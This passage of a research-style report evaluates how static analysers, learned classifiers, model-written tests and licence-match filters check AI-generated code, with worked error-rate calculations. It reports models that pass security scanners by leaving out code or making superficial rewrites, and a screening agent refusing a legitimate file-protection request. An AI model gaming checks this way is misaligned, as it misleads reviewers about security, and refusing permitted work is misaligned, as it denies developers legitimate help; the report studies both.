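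Data-flow analysis finds this version by following the visitor's text through the program. It starts with a list of sources, where outside data enters, and a list of sinks, where that data could do damage. Here the source is `request.args`, which holds what the visitor typed, and the sink is the first argument of `execute`. The analyser marks `domain` as untrusted, and then `condition`, which contains `domain`. It follows `condition` into `build_query`, which may be in another file, and marks the result. When the marked text reaches `execute`, the analyser reports the path.

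*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains that CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, converts source code into a database that includes data-flow graphs, which map where each value can go. Each security check is a query on that database.

A parameterised query should satisfy both methods:

```python
cursor.execute(
    "SELECT name FROM customers WHERE email LIKE ?", ("%@" + domain,))
```

The visitor's text still reaches `execute`, but only as the second argument, which is not a sink.

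### False alarms and misses

The pattern rule would also report `"SELECT name FROM " + TABLE`, even if `TABLE` is a fixed name that no visitor can change. Data-flow analysis would not report it in that case, because no source leads to `TABLE`.

Data-flow analysis raises false alarms when it fails to track which value goes where. For example, a program might put the visitor's text and a fixed domain into a list, but use only the fixed domain in its query. If the analyser treats everything from the list as untrusted, it will report an injection that cannot happen. *ZeroFalse* (2025) describes a false alarm of this kind from CodeQL and explains that analysers often treat every path through a program as possible to avoid missing flaws, even if this means reporting too much.

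These analysers still miss flaws, partly because their lists of sources and sinks are incomplete. If the domain arrives through a messaging library that is not on the list, the analyser never marks it as untrusted. It can also wrongly treat a function as a safeguard, such as one called `clean_text` that only removes spaces.

Neither method can check an access policy that nobody has written as a rule, so a correctly parameterised query can still return another company's records.

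### CodeShield's two tiers

CodeShield is the code analyser in Meta's LlamaFirewall. It uses regular expressions and Semgrep rules to detect more than 50 types of weakness in seven or eight programming languages (the paper gives both numbers). In the LlamaFirewall scenario, CodeShield rejects the change containing the query built by joining strings. The agent then revises the code, and CodeShield checks each new version until the query is safe.

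CodeShield's first tier is a light scan that takes about 60 milliseconds. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that in Meta's own use, this scan finds nothing suspicious in about 90% of inputs, and the check ends there. The other 10% go to a deeper scan, which takes about 300 milliseconds. The average is therefore about 90 milliseconds, less than a third of the time needed to run the deeper scan on everything.

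As with Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the second, deeper check runs only on what the first check flags. If the first check flags 85% of insecure programs and the second confirms 93% of those, together they catch 79%. Even a perfect second check would raise that only to 85%.

The first tier would need broader patterns to catch more, and these would send more harmless code to the slow scan. If it flagged 30% of inputs instead of 10%, the average time would rise to about 150 milliseconds. That might still be acceptable, particularly for an agent that already spends minutes on a task.

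### Why precision does not give the false positive rate

Chennabasappa and colleagues report 96% precision and 79% recall for CodeShield. The figures come from a 2024 test in CyberSecEval 3, an earlier Meta study, in which people labelled 50 model-written completions per language by hand.

Precision is a share of the warnings, while the false positive rate is a share of the secure code. To convert one into the other, we need to know how much of the code was insecure. If *p* is precision, *r* recall and *π* the insecure share, then

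false positive rate = *rπ*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *π*)).

CodeShield's figures are compatible with very different rates:

| Insecure share of the test completions | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 13% |

Chennabasappa and colleagues do not report what share of the test completions was insecure, so we cannot tell which row is closest. Precision would also be lower on code with fewer flaws. If half of the test completions were insecure but only 5% of a team's own code is, precision would fall to 56% on the team's code.

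The sample is also small. If 25 of the 50 completions in one language were insecure, a recall of 79% for that language would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Models from 2024 or earlier wrote the completions, and their typical mistakes may differ from those of current models.

### Checking CodeQL by hand

Two studies from 2026 compared CodeQL with human reviewers and reached very different results. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, inspected 40 programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged. CodeQL's results matched theirs on 37 programs, with one false alarm and two misses, for a precision of 95.0% and a recall of 90.5%.

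The false alarm concerned a C program that writes a number between 0 and 1, with two decimal places, into a space for 100 characters. CodeQL warned that the text might not fit, but it always does. In the example of a miss, a program requests memory and uses it without checking that the request succeeded, so it could crash if the request failed.

The recall figure is probably higher than CodeQL's recall in ordinary use, because the team selected equal numbers of flagged and clean programs. If CodeQL passes most code, this sample gives too little weight to clean programs. In the sample, 5% of CodeQL's warnings and 10% of its clean verdicts were wrong. If those rates hold, recall is about 80% when CodeQL passes 70% of a model's programs and about 51% when it passes 90%. The 10% is uncertain because it comes from two misses among 20 programs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1%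 to 32%.

CodeQL also had favourable conditions. The team used 41 checks, 12 of them written for particular test scenarios, and looked only for the weaknesses that each task was likely to produce. Earlier researchers had already found and corrected errors in the checks.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) used a much larger sample, 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. Reviewers checked each program only for the weakness its task was designed to test, and found it in 39% of them. CodeQL's recall was 34% and its precision was 67%. Semgrep's recall was higher, at 54%, but its precision was 52%, so nearly half of its warnings were wrong.

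In one of the misses, neither analyser reported a problem with a program meant to redirect users only to addresses at example.com. The program compared the address with a text pattern, but some addresses match the pattern and still lead to another site. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure.

Combining the analysers has limited benefit. Requiring both to flag a program raised precision to 76% but lowered recall to 30%. Accepting a warning from either would raise recall to about 58%, but I calculate from the published figures that it would also wrongly flag about 37% of the secure programs.

 

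### What a clean scan says about security

A developer whose code passes the scan needs to know how likely it is to be insecure anyway. With *f* as the false positive rate, that probability is

*π*(1 − *r*) / (*π*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)).

Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote for three sets of Python tasks. They judged the programs' security separately, using a language model for RiskyPy, live attacks for BaxBench, and security tests for SecEvalPlus. The table shows their results and those for the two analysers from Firouzi and Ghafari's study. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

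| Programs and analyser | Insecure overall | Recall | False positive rate | Insecure despite a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy, Semgrep and Bandit | 45.5% | 93.8% | 86% | 27% |
| BaxBench, Semgrep and Bandit | 41.0% | 32.4% | 36% | 42% |
| SecEvalPlus, Semgrep and Bandit | 62.0% | 4.2% | 2% | 61% |
| GPT-4o programs, CodeQL | 39% | 34% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o programs, Semgrep | 39% | 54% | 32% | 30% |

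A clean scan lowered the chance of a flaw most on RiskyPy, but only about a tenth of the programs there scanned clean, because the tasks in this set tend to trigger warnings even when the code is secure. On SecEvalPlus, a clean scan was almost no evidence that a program was secure. Many of the weaknesses in that set have no recognisable pattern in the code, so the analysers rarely reported anything.

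On BaxBench, programs with no scanner warnings were slightly more likely to be insecure than the average program. The most common warning was about the network address that the tests require programs to use, which has little to do with whether the benchmark's attacks succeed.

The RiskyPy false positive rate is the least certain, because people disagree about what counts as insecure. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers to label 50 of the programs, and the engineers agreed on only 33. One considered 30 secure, while the other considered only 17 secure. The language model agreed with each engineer slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other. A stricter judge would have counted some of the false alarms as real flaws.

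### Broken code often passes

A program can also pass a security scan because it does very little, as the Carnegie Mellon and Illinois teams found when their models learned to leave out the code.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) compared analysers with executable tests on the output of three methods for making models write secure code. The methods were SafeCoder and PromSec, the training and repair methods from earlier sections, and SVEN, which steers an older code model with a learned prefix, a set of numbers placed before the prompt. All figures are percentages of the outputs the researchers expected.

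| Method | Passed by CodeQL | Passed by Bandit | Did not run correctly | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3 | 61.2 | 46.0 | 5.8 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 54.6 | 37.0 | 3.0 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 80.7 | 60.0 | 13.3 |

SVEN produced no program for about a fifth of the expected outputs. Of the programs it did produce, 83.5% passed CodeQL's checks, but 7.3% were both secure and working.

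Much of the gap comes from broken code. CodeQL flagged 13.1% of SVEN's expected outputs, while 46.0% did not run correctly. Even if every flagged program was broken, another 32.9% were broken but had a clean scan. Broken programs therefore make up at least 49% of SVEN's clean scans. The same calculation gives at least 59% for PromSec, which had by far the best CodeQL score.

These figures show why a pass rate from an analyser is a poor measure of a code generator. They do not measure CodeQL's recall, because CodeQL is not meant to check whether a program works correctly.

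The three methods used fairly weak models, and stronger models break fewer programs. But even newer models may rarely write code that is both secure and working. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 307 tasks, each with its own functional and security tests. The strongest model passed both kinds of tests on fewer than 15% of the tasks in each of three languages, although it passed the functional tests on nearly 39% of the Python tasks.

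Tests can also miss unsafe behaviour. Patir and colleagues describe two programs that receive a path to a file outside the permitted folder. One rejects the path at once, while the other tries to open the file first. Both return nothing and exit normally, so a test that compares only their output cannot distinguish them. Data-flow analysis could catch the second program, because the untrusted path reaches the call that opens the file. But the analysis would have to recognise the first program's check as a safeguard, or it would flag both.

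### Flaws outside the rules

Pourleyli and colleagues looked for exploitable flaws in the 654 of their 1,355 files that had passed both Bandit and Semgrep without warnings. A language model flagged possible weaknesses in 235 of these, and an agent then tried to demonstrate each weakness by running the code. It succeeded in 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654.

The agent tested only the weaknesses that the language model flagged, so files that appeared clean may still contain flaws. The 12.7% is also a poor guide to everyday code, because the files came from collections of deliberately risky or vulnerable code. One collection, RedCode, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. In SecurityEval, which has more ordinary programming tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses.

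The types of weakness are more informative. Neither analyser reported any of the following types anywhere in the 1,355 files:

| Weakness | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers where security needs unpredictable ones (CWE-338) | 15 |
| Password hashing that is too quick to resist guessing (CWE-916) | 9 |
| File names or paths that an outsider can control (CWE-73) | 6 |
| No limit on the resources a user can consume (CWE-770) | 6 |
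| Missing permission checks (CWE-862) | 6 |

Some of these gaps look easy to close with new rules. An analyser can recognise a fast hashing function by name, though it may need to check whether the program uses it for passwords. Missing permission checks are harder to detect, because the flaw is missing code and the analyser has to determine where a check belongs.

The 15 cases of predictable random numbers deserve some caution because the same language model ran both the search and the demonstrations, and it confirmed every case of this type that it had suspected. Pourleyli and colleagues note that such a demonstration often shows only that the generator is not designed for security, which matters for a password-reset code but not for shuffling a playlist.

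### Code written to satisfy the scanner

A clean scan is weaker evidence of security when the model has already revised the code in response to the analyser's warnings. In the customer function, moving the joined text into a separate variable would stop the first pattern rule from matching but leave the injection in place. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns that static analysis can reward superficial rewrites of this kind.

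Lunghi and colleagues compared methods that pass warnings to the model with unguided generation on RiskyPy. The share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of working programs that the separate judge considered secure rose significantly in only 2.

One repair loop cut the share of flagged programs from 74.0% to 1.4% for the smallest model, but 52.0% of the resulting programs had no warnings and did not work.

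Scanning the finished code with a different analyser helps less if the two have similar rules. Semgrep and Bandit both look for `eval`, `pickle`, shell commands and unsafe XML parsing, and Lunghi and colleagues found that their warnings rose and fell together on RiskyPy. Ren sets a stricter standard for flaws that static tools miss, requiring a test that triggers the flaw or a concrete demonstration of how an attacker could reach it. The same standard would suit repairs, which could be checked by running the attack that worked on the old version against the new one, along with the program's ordinary tests.

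## Learned classifiers and test runs on the finished code

The Nova challenge banned static analysers while a system was running, so AlquistCoder checks its answers with a small model that Kobza and colleagues trained to recognise code an analyser would flag. This output classifier learns whatever features separate the vulnerable programs in its training data from the safe ones, rather than using a list of sources and sinks. It returns only a label, without the line number and explanation that an analyser would give.

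### Training on accepted and rejected answers

The output classifier uses ModernBERT Large, like the intent classifier, along with some hand-written rules. The team took all of the roughly 25,000 training samples from its existing preference-training data. Rejected answers in which CodeGuru had confirmed a flaw became the vulnerable examples, and preferred answers that had passed the team's checks became the safe ones.

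Reusing the pairs may have trained the classifier to recognise which model wrote the code instead of whether the code is vulnerable. In the pairs that the team considered most valuable, Claude wrote the safe answer and AlquistCoder's own coding model wrote the vulnerable one. The coding model writes every answer in the running system, so a classifier that treated its style as a sign of vulnerability would flag too much safe code. Other pairs, which contrast Claude's flawed draft with its repair, don't have this problem. Kobza and colleagues do not report testing whether the classifier relies on authorship.

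The coding model also learned from the same pairs to avoid the flaws they contain. The flaws it still writes are probably ones the pairs cover poorly, so the classifier has had little chance to learn them either.

### What 88% accuracy means

Kobza and colleagues tested the classifier on code that their model had written in the tournaments, using CodeGuru's verdicts as the correct answers. Its accuracy was 88%, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 34%. Together, these figures imply how much of the code was vulnerable. If *π* is the vulnerable share, the two kinds of error must add up to 12% of all samples:

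0.34*π* + 0.10(1 − *π*) = 0.12.

This gives a vulnerable share of about 8%. For 1,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 55 | 28 | 83 |
| Sound | 92 | 825 | 917 |
| Total | 147 | 853 | 1,000 |

Only 55 of the 147 flagged answers are vulnerable, a precision of about 37%. Of the 853 answers that pass, 28 (3.3%) are vulnerable, less than half the 8.3% rate among all 1,000 answers.

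These numbers are approximate because the published rates are rounded, and the calculation depends on the small difference between 12% and 10%. From rounding alone, the vulnerable share could be anywhere between about 4% and 12.5%, and the precision between about 21% and 50%.

The classifier's 88% accuracy is worse than the 92% or so it would have had by passing everything.

Low precision does less damage here than at the input, because the system rewrites a flagged answer instead of refusing the request. But it would still rewrite 92 sound answers along with 55 flawed ones, and each rewrite takes time and could break working code.

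Kobza and colleagues link the error rates to their training data, in which vulnerable samples were a small minority. That could explain the misses, but it is less convincing for the false alarms, because a classifier trained mostly on safe code usually flags too little. This one flagged about 15% of the answers when about 8% were vulnerable. Some of the excess might come from the hand-written rules, or from the classifier having learned to associate the coding model's style with vulnerable code.

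The error rates also measure agreement with CodeGuru rather than security itself. If the classifier caught a real flaw that CodeGuru missed, the test would count it as a false alarm, and if both missed a flaw, the test would count the pass as correct. CodeGuru's low confirmation rate on PurpCode's vulnerable samples suggests that it could miss many flaws.

The guardrails added little on CyberSecEval 2, which uses a different scanner. They removed about 19% of the remaining flaws on instruction tasks and 3% on code completion, where the share of secure answers rose from 89.2% to 89.5%. The published pass rates are consistent with 351 tasks in each set, which would make the gains five instruction tasks and one completion task. If the classifier had caught 66% of the flaws and rewriting had fixed even half of those, about a third of the flaws would have disappeared. Either the classifier caught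 fewer flaws on this code or the rewrites often failed.

### How BlueCodeAgent checks a suspected flaw

Running the code can help separate correct flags from false alarms. *BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a system that does this for vulnerable code and also screens requests. The system uses general-purpose language models and needs no retraining. For each case, it looks up relevant examples and writes a new constitution from them.

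1. **Retrieve.** The system finds the three most similar cases in a library of safe and unsafe examples.
2. **Summarise.** GPT-4o turns these into a constitution, here a short list of principles that distinguish safe code from unsafe code.
3. **Judge.** A language model examines the code with the constitution in its prompt. If it finds no vulnerability, the code passes and the process ends.
4. **Test.** If the model suspects a flaw, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a program that tries to trigger it, and the system runs this program in an isolated container.
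5. **Decide.** The model gives a final verdict based on the code, its first analysis, the constitution and the test results.

In one example, a function should let ordinary users see only their own profile and administrators see any profile. The code enforces this correctly, but the model reported a missing permission check. With the constitution, it marked the main rules as correct but still reported a flaw, partly because someone might add an unsafe feature later. Claude then wrote six tests, including one in which an ordinary user requests someone else's profile. After the function passed all six, the model no longer reported a flaw.

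A static analyser would struggle to judge this permission check, but Claude could test it because the function's description and the user roles made the policy fairly clear. If the code had shown every profile to every user without explanation, Claude would have had to guess whether that was intended.

Model-written tests can also report ordinary bugs as security flaws. One of the six would have reported a vulnerability if an administrator could not open another user's profile. That would be a bug, but it would not expose any data.

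### Near-perfect scores on requests

Guo, Nie and colleagues score each task by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

*TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that catches nothing. The formula leaves out true negatives, so letting acceptable items through does not directly raise F1.

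| Task | GPT-4o asked directly | BlueCodeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for discriminatory code | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Malicious requests based on RedCode | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Malicious requests based on RMCBench | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Prompt injection | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Vulnerable code, with GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.68 |

In its conference abstract, *BlueCodeAgent* reports an average F1 improvement of 14.7% across the tasks with GPT-4o. Most of that comes from checking requests, since the improvement in detecting vulnerable code is only about 6%.

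The request scores are less impressive than they look because the harmless requests are easy to recognise. They come from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises that have little to do with security. A published example shows the risk. BlueCodeAgent refuses a request for a program that encodes a file and displays a screen asking for a password, because its constitution treats that combination as a sign of malice and describes harmless requests as well-defined exercises without security features.

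The benchmark counts this refusal as correct, but a developer who wants to protect private files could make the same request. We can infer little from a near-perfect F1 on this test about how often BlueCodeAgent would refuse legitimate security work.

BlueCodeAgent's scores on data from other researchers were mixed. It scored 0.92 on a set of requests for discriminatory code, where GPT-4o alone scored 0.04. On a set of prompt injections it scored only 0.40, though this was the best result of any method tested.

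### What constitutions and test runs contribute

For vulnerable code, Guo, Nie and colleagues used 140 vulnerable samples and 140 safe ones from *SeCodePLT* (2024), a benchmark whose samples include a vulnerable and a repaired version of the same code. Its developers ran both versions to confirm that both worked as intended and that only the repaired one passed the security tests, so these labels are more reliable than labels from a scanner. The samples cover 14 types of weakness, none of which are among the 13 in BlueCodeAgent's library of vulnerable code.

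The table shows how many samples each version got wrong. The rows for "both" are the full system.

| Model and method | Flawed samples missed, of 140 | Sound samples flagged, of 140 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 19 | 116 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, test runs only | 28 | 97 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, constitution only | 11 | 120 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, both | 12 | 109 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked directly | 24 | 54 | 0.75 |
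| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, test runs only | 29 | 42 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, constitution only | 17 | 62 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both | 21 | 50 | 0.77 |

Constitutions made both models more suspicious. GPT-4o missed 8 fewer flaws and Claude 7 fewer, but both flagged more sound code.

Test runs had the opposite effect. Without constitutions, they cut false positives by 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for Claude, an average of 19.3%, while misses rose by 9 and 5. When the system already had constitutions, adding test runs cut false positives by 9% and 19%. The full system still flagged only 6% and 7% less sound code than the models did when asked directly.

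With GPT-4o, the full system flagged 78% of the sound code samples. Half of all samples were flawed, and 54% of the flags were correct, so a flag was very weak evidence that the code was vulnerable. A check that flagged every sample would score an F1 of 0.67, almost the same as the full system's 0.68. Lunghi and colleagues found the same weakness in static analysers on RiskyPy, where warnings were correct only about 1.05 times as often as random ones.

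Claude was much better, with 70% of its flags correct, but it did best with a simpler method, in which it received the retrieved programs themselves and no constitution or test runs. It then missed 23 flaws, flagged 44 sound samples and scored 0.78. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method, since GPT-4o flagged 129 of the 140 sound samples when it used the same method.

The contents of the library also made little difference. When the team replaced it with a general collection of cybersecurity questions and answers, GPT-4o's F1 with constitutions and test runs fell from 0.68 to 0.67. Models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters wrote constitutions about as useful as GPT-4o's, and GPT-5's were longer but not significantly more useful.

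Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance in a test with 280 samples. *SeCodePLT* also contains up to ten variants of each original example, made by rewording the task or renaming variables, so some of the samples may be close copies of one another.

A second test, on 57 programs from CWEval, gives no stronger support. BlueCodeAgent with GPT-4o scored 0.73. PurpCode, used here to judge code instead of writing it, scored 0.72, the same as a check that flagged every program would score.

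### Why test runs cannot recover a missed flaw

BlueCodeAgent tests only code that its first judgment has flagged, so testing can lower recall but not raise it, as with CodeShield's second tier. With a constitution, Claude flagged 123 of the 140 flawed samples. The other 17 passed untested, though a good test might have exposed some of them. Testing then led the system to withdraw 4 of the 123 correct warnings, for a final recall of 85%.

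If a test finds nothing, the warning may have been wrong, or the test may have been inadequate. One of the weakness types in the samples is a race condition, in which a program checks something, such as a file's permissions, and an attacker changes it before the program uses it. The flaw appears only if the timing is right, so a test could run many times without triggering it.

It therefore makes sense to combine constitutions with test runs. The constitution causes the first judgment to flag more code, so more flaws reach the sandbox, and the tests remove some of the extra false alarms.

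AlquistCoder's figures allow a rough estimate of what test runs might add to a learned classifier. If test runs kept 97% of the correct flags and 81% of the false ones, as they did for Claude with constitutions, about 53 flawed and 74 sound answers would stay flagged out of the original 147. Precision would rise from 37% to 42%, and the number of missed flawed answers would rise from 28 to 30. The improvement could be larger, because the sound samples in BlueCodeAgent's test were repaired versions of vulnerable code and therefore unusually easy to mistake for it.

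Testing all code could catch flaws that were missed earlier, but it would be slow. BlueCodeAgent takes an average of about 29 seconds per sample with GPT-4o, and a test run accounts for 21 of them. The average is high partly because GPT-4o flags so much code. If it flagged 15% of samples, as AlquistCoder's classifier did, the average would be about 10 seconds. Guo, Nie and colleagues consider the system well suited to code review before a merge, where a half-minute delay matters less than in a chat.

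### Why LlamaFirewall scored 0.06

LlamaFirewall had an F1 of 0.06 on the same 280 samples, which means it caught between 4 and 9 of the 140 flaws, depending on how many sound samples it flagged. In Meta's own test, CodeShield had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, which correspond to an F1 of 0.87.

The two scores may measure different components. LlamaFirewall is a collection of scanners, and Guo, Nie and colleagues do not say which one they ran on the code. According to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, CodeShield is the only scanner that covers insecure code written by accident. PromptGuard looks for jailbreaks, which a program with a missing permission check does not contain. If the team ran only PromptGuard, the score of 0.06 does not measure CodeShield's performance.

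The published results don't settle whether Guo, Nie and colleagues used CodeShield. They describe CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit as static analysis but list LlamaFirewall under "direct testing", the same label they use for Llama Guard, a content classifier. That suggests they may not have used CodeShield. But the three static analysers also did badly, with F1 scores of 0.01, 0.13 and 0.22. CodeShield relies partly on Semgrep rules, so it could plausibly have produced LlamaFirewall's score of 0.06.

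Even if the team did run CodeShield, the two tests measure different things. Meta's figures predate the LlamaFirewall paper. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) reported them for the Insecure Code Detector, a set of 189 rules. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) repeats the figures and confirms that CodeShield uses this detector.

Bhatt and colleagues built their test in a way that favoured the detector. They used its rules to find insecure lines in open-source projects, then gave language models either the ten lines before an insecure line or an instruction to write similar code. The hand-labelled completions came from these prompts. The detector therefore already had a rule for any original mistake that a model reproduced, and a flaw that no rule covered could enter the test only by accident.

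For example, the rules can find a call to C's `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits, and the models then receive prompts that invite the same call. No rule would find a profile function that doesn't check who is asking, so the test would contain few prompts that invite this mistake. The 79% recall was therefore measured on code chosen because it resembles code the detector can already flag. *SeCodePLT* instead starts from a list of weakness types that includes missing permission checks.

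The tests also define insecure code differently. Bhatt and colleagues designed the detector to find risky practices, whether or not an attacker could exploit them in a particular program. *SeCodePLT* mostly requires a test that fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one. Flagging a call to `strcpy` with text that always fits would count as a correct detection under the first definition and a false alarm under the second.

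The format of the samples may have limited the static analysers too. The profile function receives its user numbers as ordinary arguments, and the sample contains no web request, so a data-flow analyser may find no source of untrusted input to trace. CodeQL could do better on the complete application.

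## Checking generated code against licensed sources

The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the copied image-compression routine, is a copyleft licence. Anyone may reuse the code, but those who distribute software built on it may have to release that software under the same licence.

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, require less but still set conditions. One of the most common is attribution, as the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, explained in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026). Any copy of the code must come with a copy of the licence, including the author's name and copyright notice.

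A model that reproduces one function from the middle of a public project's file may leave out the license notice at the top, which a developer copying the file could usually see. The user may then not know that any conditions apply.

### How a match check works

A match check compares generated code with an index of public code. A basic version would handle the image routine in six steps:

1. Normalise the text by removing differences that don't matter, such as spaces and line breaks.
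2. Break the text into overlapping fragments. With fragments of 50 characters, the first covers characters 1 to 50, the next covers 2 to 51, and so on. A routine of 800 characters gives 751 fragments.
3. Look up each fragment in the index. The index stores a hash, a short number calculated from the text, for each fragment of public code, so the program doesn't have to read the original files.
4. Join neighbouring matches from the same file and ignore the result if it is too short. For example, 101 consecutive fragments of 50 characters make up a match of 150 characters.
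5. Retrieve the licence of each matching file or project.
6. Block the code, or show it with its possible sources and their licences.

The check has to be fast because the developer is waiting for a suggestion. GitHub allows 10 to 20 milliseconds for it in Copilot, its coding assistant, and has billions of files to index. An early version of the check ignored whitespace, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022).

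### Copilot and Amazon Q Developer

The table compares Copilot's check with the one in Amazon Q Developer, a rival assistant, based on GitHub's documentation and AWS's *Using code references*.

| | GitHub Copilot | Amazon Q Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Length compared | About 150 characters, including surrounding code | Not given |
| Code in the index | All public repositories on GitHub.com | Not given |
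| Index updates | Every few months | Not given |
| Default setting | Not given | Suggestions with references on in most editors |
| Match rate | Typically under 1% of suggestions | Not given |
| False positive rate | Not given | Not given |

Copilot users can choose to block or allow matching suggestions, unless their organisation has chosen for them. With Block, Copilot hides a suggestion if it finds a match "or a near match", a term GitHub does not define. With Allow, the developer can see links to the matching files and any licence GitHub found.

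Copilot's index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and it may lack recently added code. For suggestions in the editor, Copilot provides references only when the developer accepts the suggestion without changing it.

The check is weaker for Copilot's coding agent, which works on its own in the background. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the agent does not support the Block setting. Even if an organisation has chosen it, the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in the session log. A developer who reviews only the finished change could miss the match.

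In Amazon Q, turning references off is the stricter setting because it removes suggestions that have references. In some editors, administrators can impose this setting on a whole organisation. With references on, a log shows the licence, the source and the matching part of the code. Kiro's *Code references* describes a similar log in Kiro, a newer Amazon coding tool.

Neither GitHub nor AWS gives a false positive rate in this documentation, but Copilot's match rate puts a rough upper limit on Copilot's false positive rate. If Copilot flags fewer than 100 of every 10,000 suggestions, and nearly all suggestions are acceptable, it can wrongly flag at most about 1% of the acceptable ones. Its precision, the share of flagged suggestions that are real copies, could still be 5% or 95%. The number of copies the check misses also can't be calculated from the match rate.

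### A common idiom that nobody copied

GitHub suggests that developers test code referencing with FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise. The program counts upwards, replacing multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". A plain solution in JavaScript has just over 150 characters even without spaces, so it can pass the length threshold. GitHub's sample log lists one match under version 3 of the GPL and another with no licence found.

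Thousands of people could have written the same program independently, so the text match is correct but is a false positive if the purpose is to find copied code. The Block setting deprives the developer of an ordinary suggestion, while Allow may lead the developer to conclude wrongly that the whole project has to adopt the GPL.

A higher length threshold would remove some of these matches but also miss shorter copies. The check could also ignore code that appears in many projects, on the assumption that it is an idiom, but this would miss popular licensed code that people have copied widely.

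People can sort matches by hand only on a small scale. In an early study of Copilot, GitHub (2021) used an automatic filter to select 473 suggestions, then sorted them by hand to find those with specific overlap in code or comments.

### LiCoEval's stricter standard

A match is better evidence of copying if the passage is long and complicated and includes the original author's comments. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used these features to define "striking similarity", a legal term for similarity that rules out independent creation.

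They worked with WizardCoder, a 15-billion-parameter model, because its training data was public. They asked it to complete 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 it had not seen, then compared the results with the originals. Some completions of unseen functions had a perfect similarity score, so text similarity alone could not prove copying. The team settled on four conditions:

- The original function body has more than 10 lines.
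- Its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code, is above 3.
- At least one of three measures of text similarity is above 0.6.
- At least one comment is identical.

In the first test, 24 completions met all four conditions, all for functions from the training data. The team repeated the test on new functions with two models and found 33 more, again all for functions from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers reviewed these 33 pairs without knowing where the code came from. On average, they ruled out independent creation for 32.

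The second test included 20,000 completions of unseen functions and produced no false alarms, which suggests a false positive rate below about 0.015%. A commercial filter with the same standard would probably have a higher rate. Xu and colleagues had excluded any unseen function that closely resembled one in the training data, which would have removed many common idioms. They also compared each completion with only one original, while a filter that searches billions of files has many more chances of an accidental match.

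The standard probably misses many copies, as the team acknowledges. A copied function with no comments, for example, can never meet the fourth condition.

Xu and colleagues then tested 14 models on 4,187 functions from widely reused files with clear licence notices. When a completion met the standard, they asked the model for the licence. The table shows the three models the team considered best at coding, plus Codestral, which had the most matches.

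| Model | Strikingly similar completions | Correct licence | Correct licence, copyleft only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 74% | 0 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 69% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% | 0 of 1 |
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 73% | 0 of 4 |

Across all 14 models, the models gave the right licence in only 2 of the 25 copyleft cases. At least for models of that period, asking the model where its code came from could not replace checking the code against an index.

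The share of similar completions is a poor guide to everyday use. The functions came from files that typically appeared in dozens of projects, so models were more likely to have memorised them. The prompts also gave the original function's name and description, which a developer writing something new would not normally supply.

### The effect of surrounding code

A model may reproduce more licensed code when it can see the surrounding code. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write each of 6,917 Java methods from popular copyleft projects five times. They considered a similarity above 0.7 suspicious.

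| What the prompt contained | Average similarity above 0.7 | At least one of five versions above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The method's signature and description | 1.48% | 3.35% |
| The rest of the class as well | 9.73% | 19.50% |

Colombo and colleagues warn that a developer who accepts one copied method may become more likely to receive others from the same project. This could matter for coding agents, which routinely read the surrounding files before writing code.

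Some of the increase may occur because the rest of the class shows which variables and helper functions are available, leaving few sensible ways to write the missing method. The study had no comparison group of methods that GPT-4 could not have seen, so it can't separate this effect from memorisation. The test also gave GPT-4 the original copyleft class, which a developer would have only when working on that project or after copying much of it.

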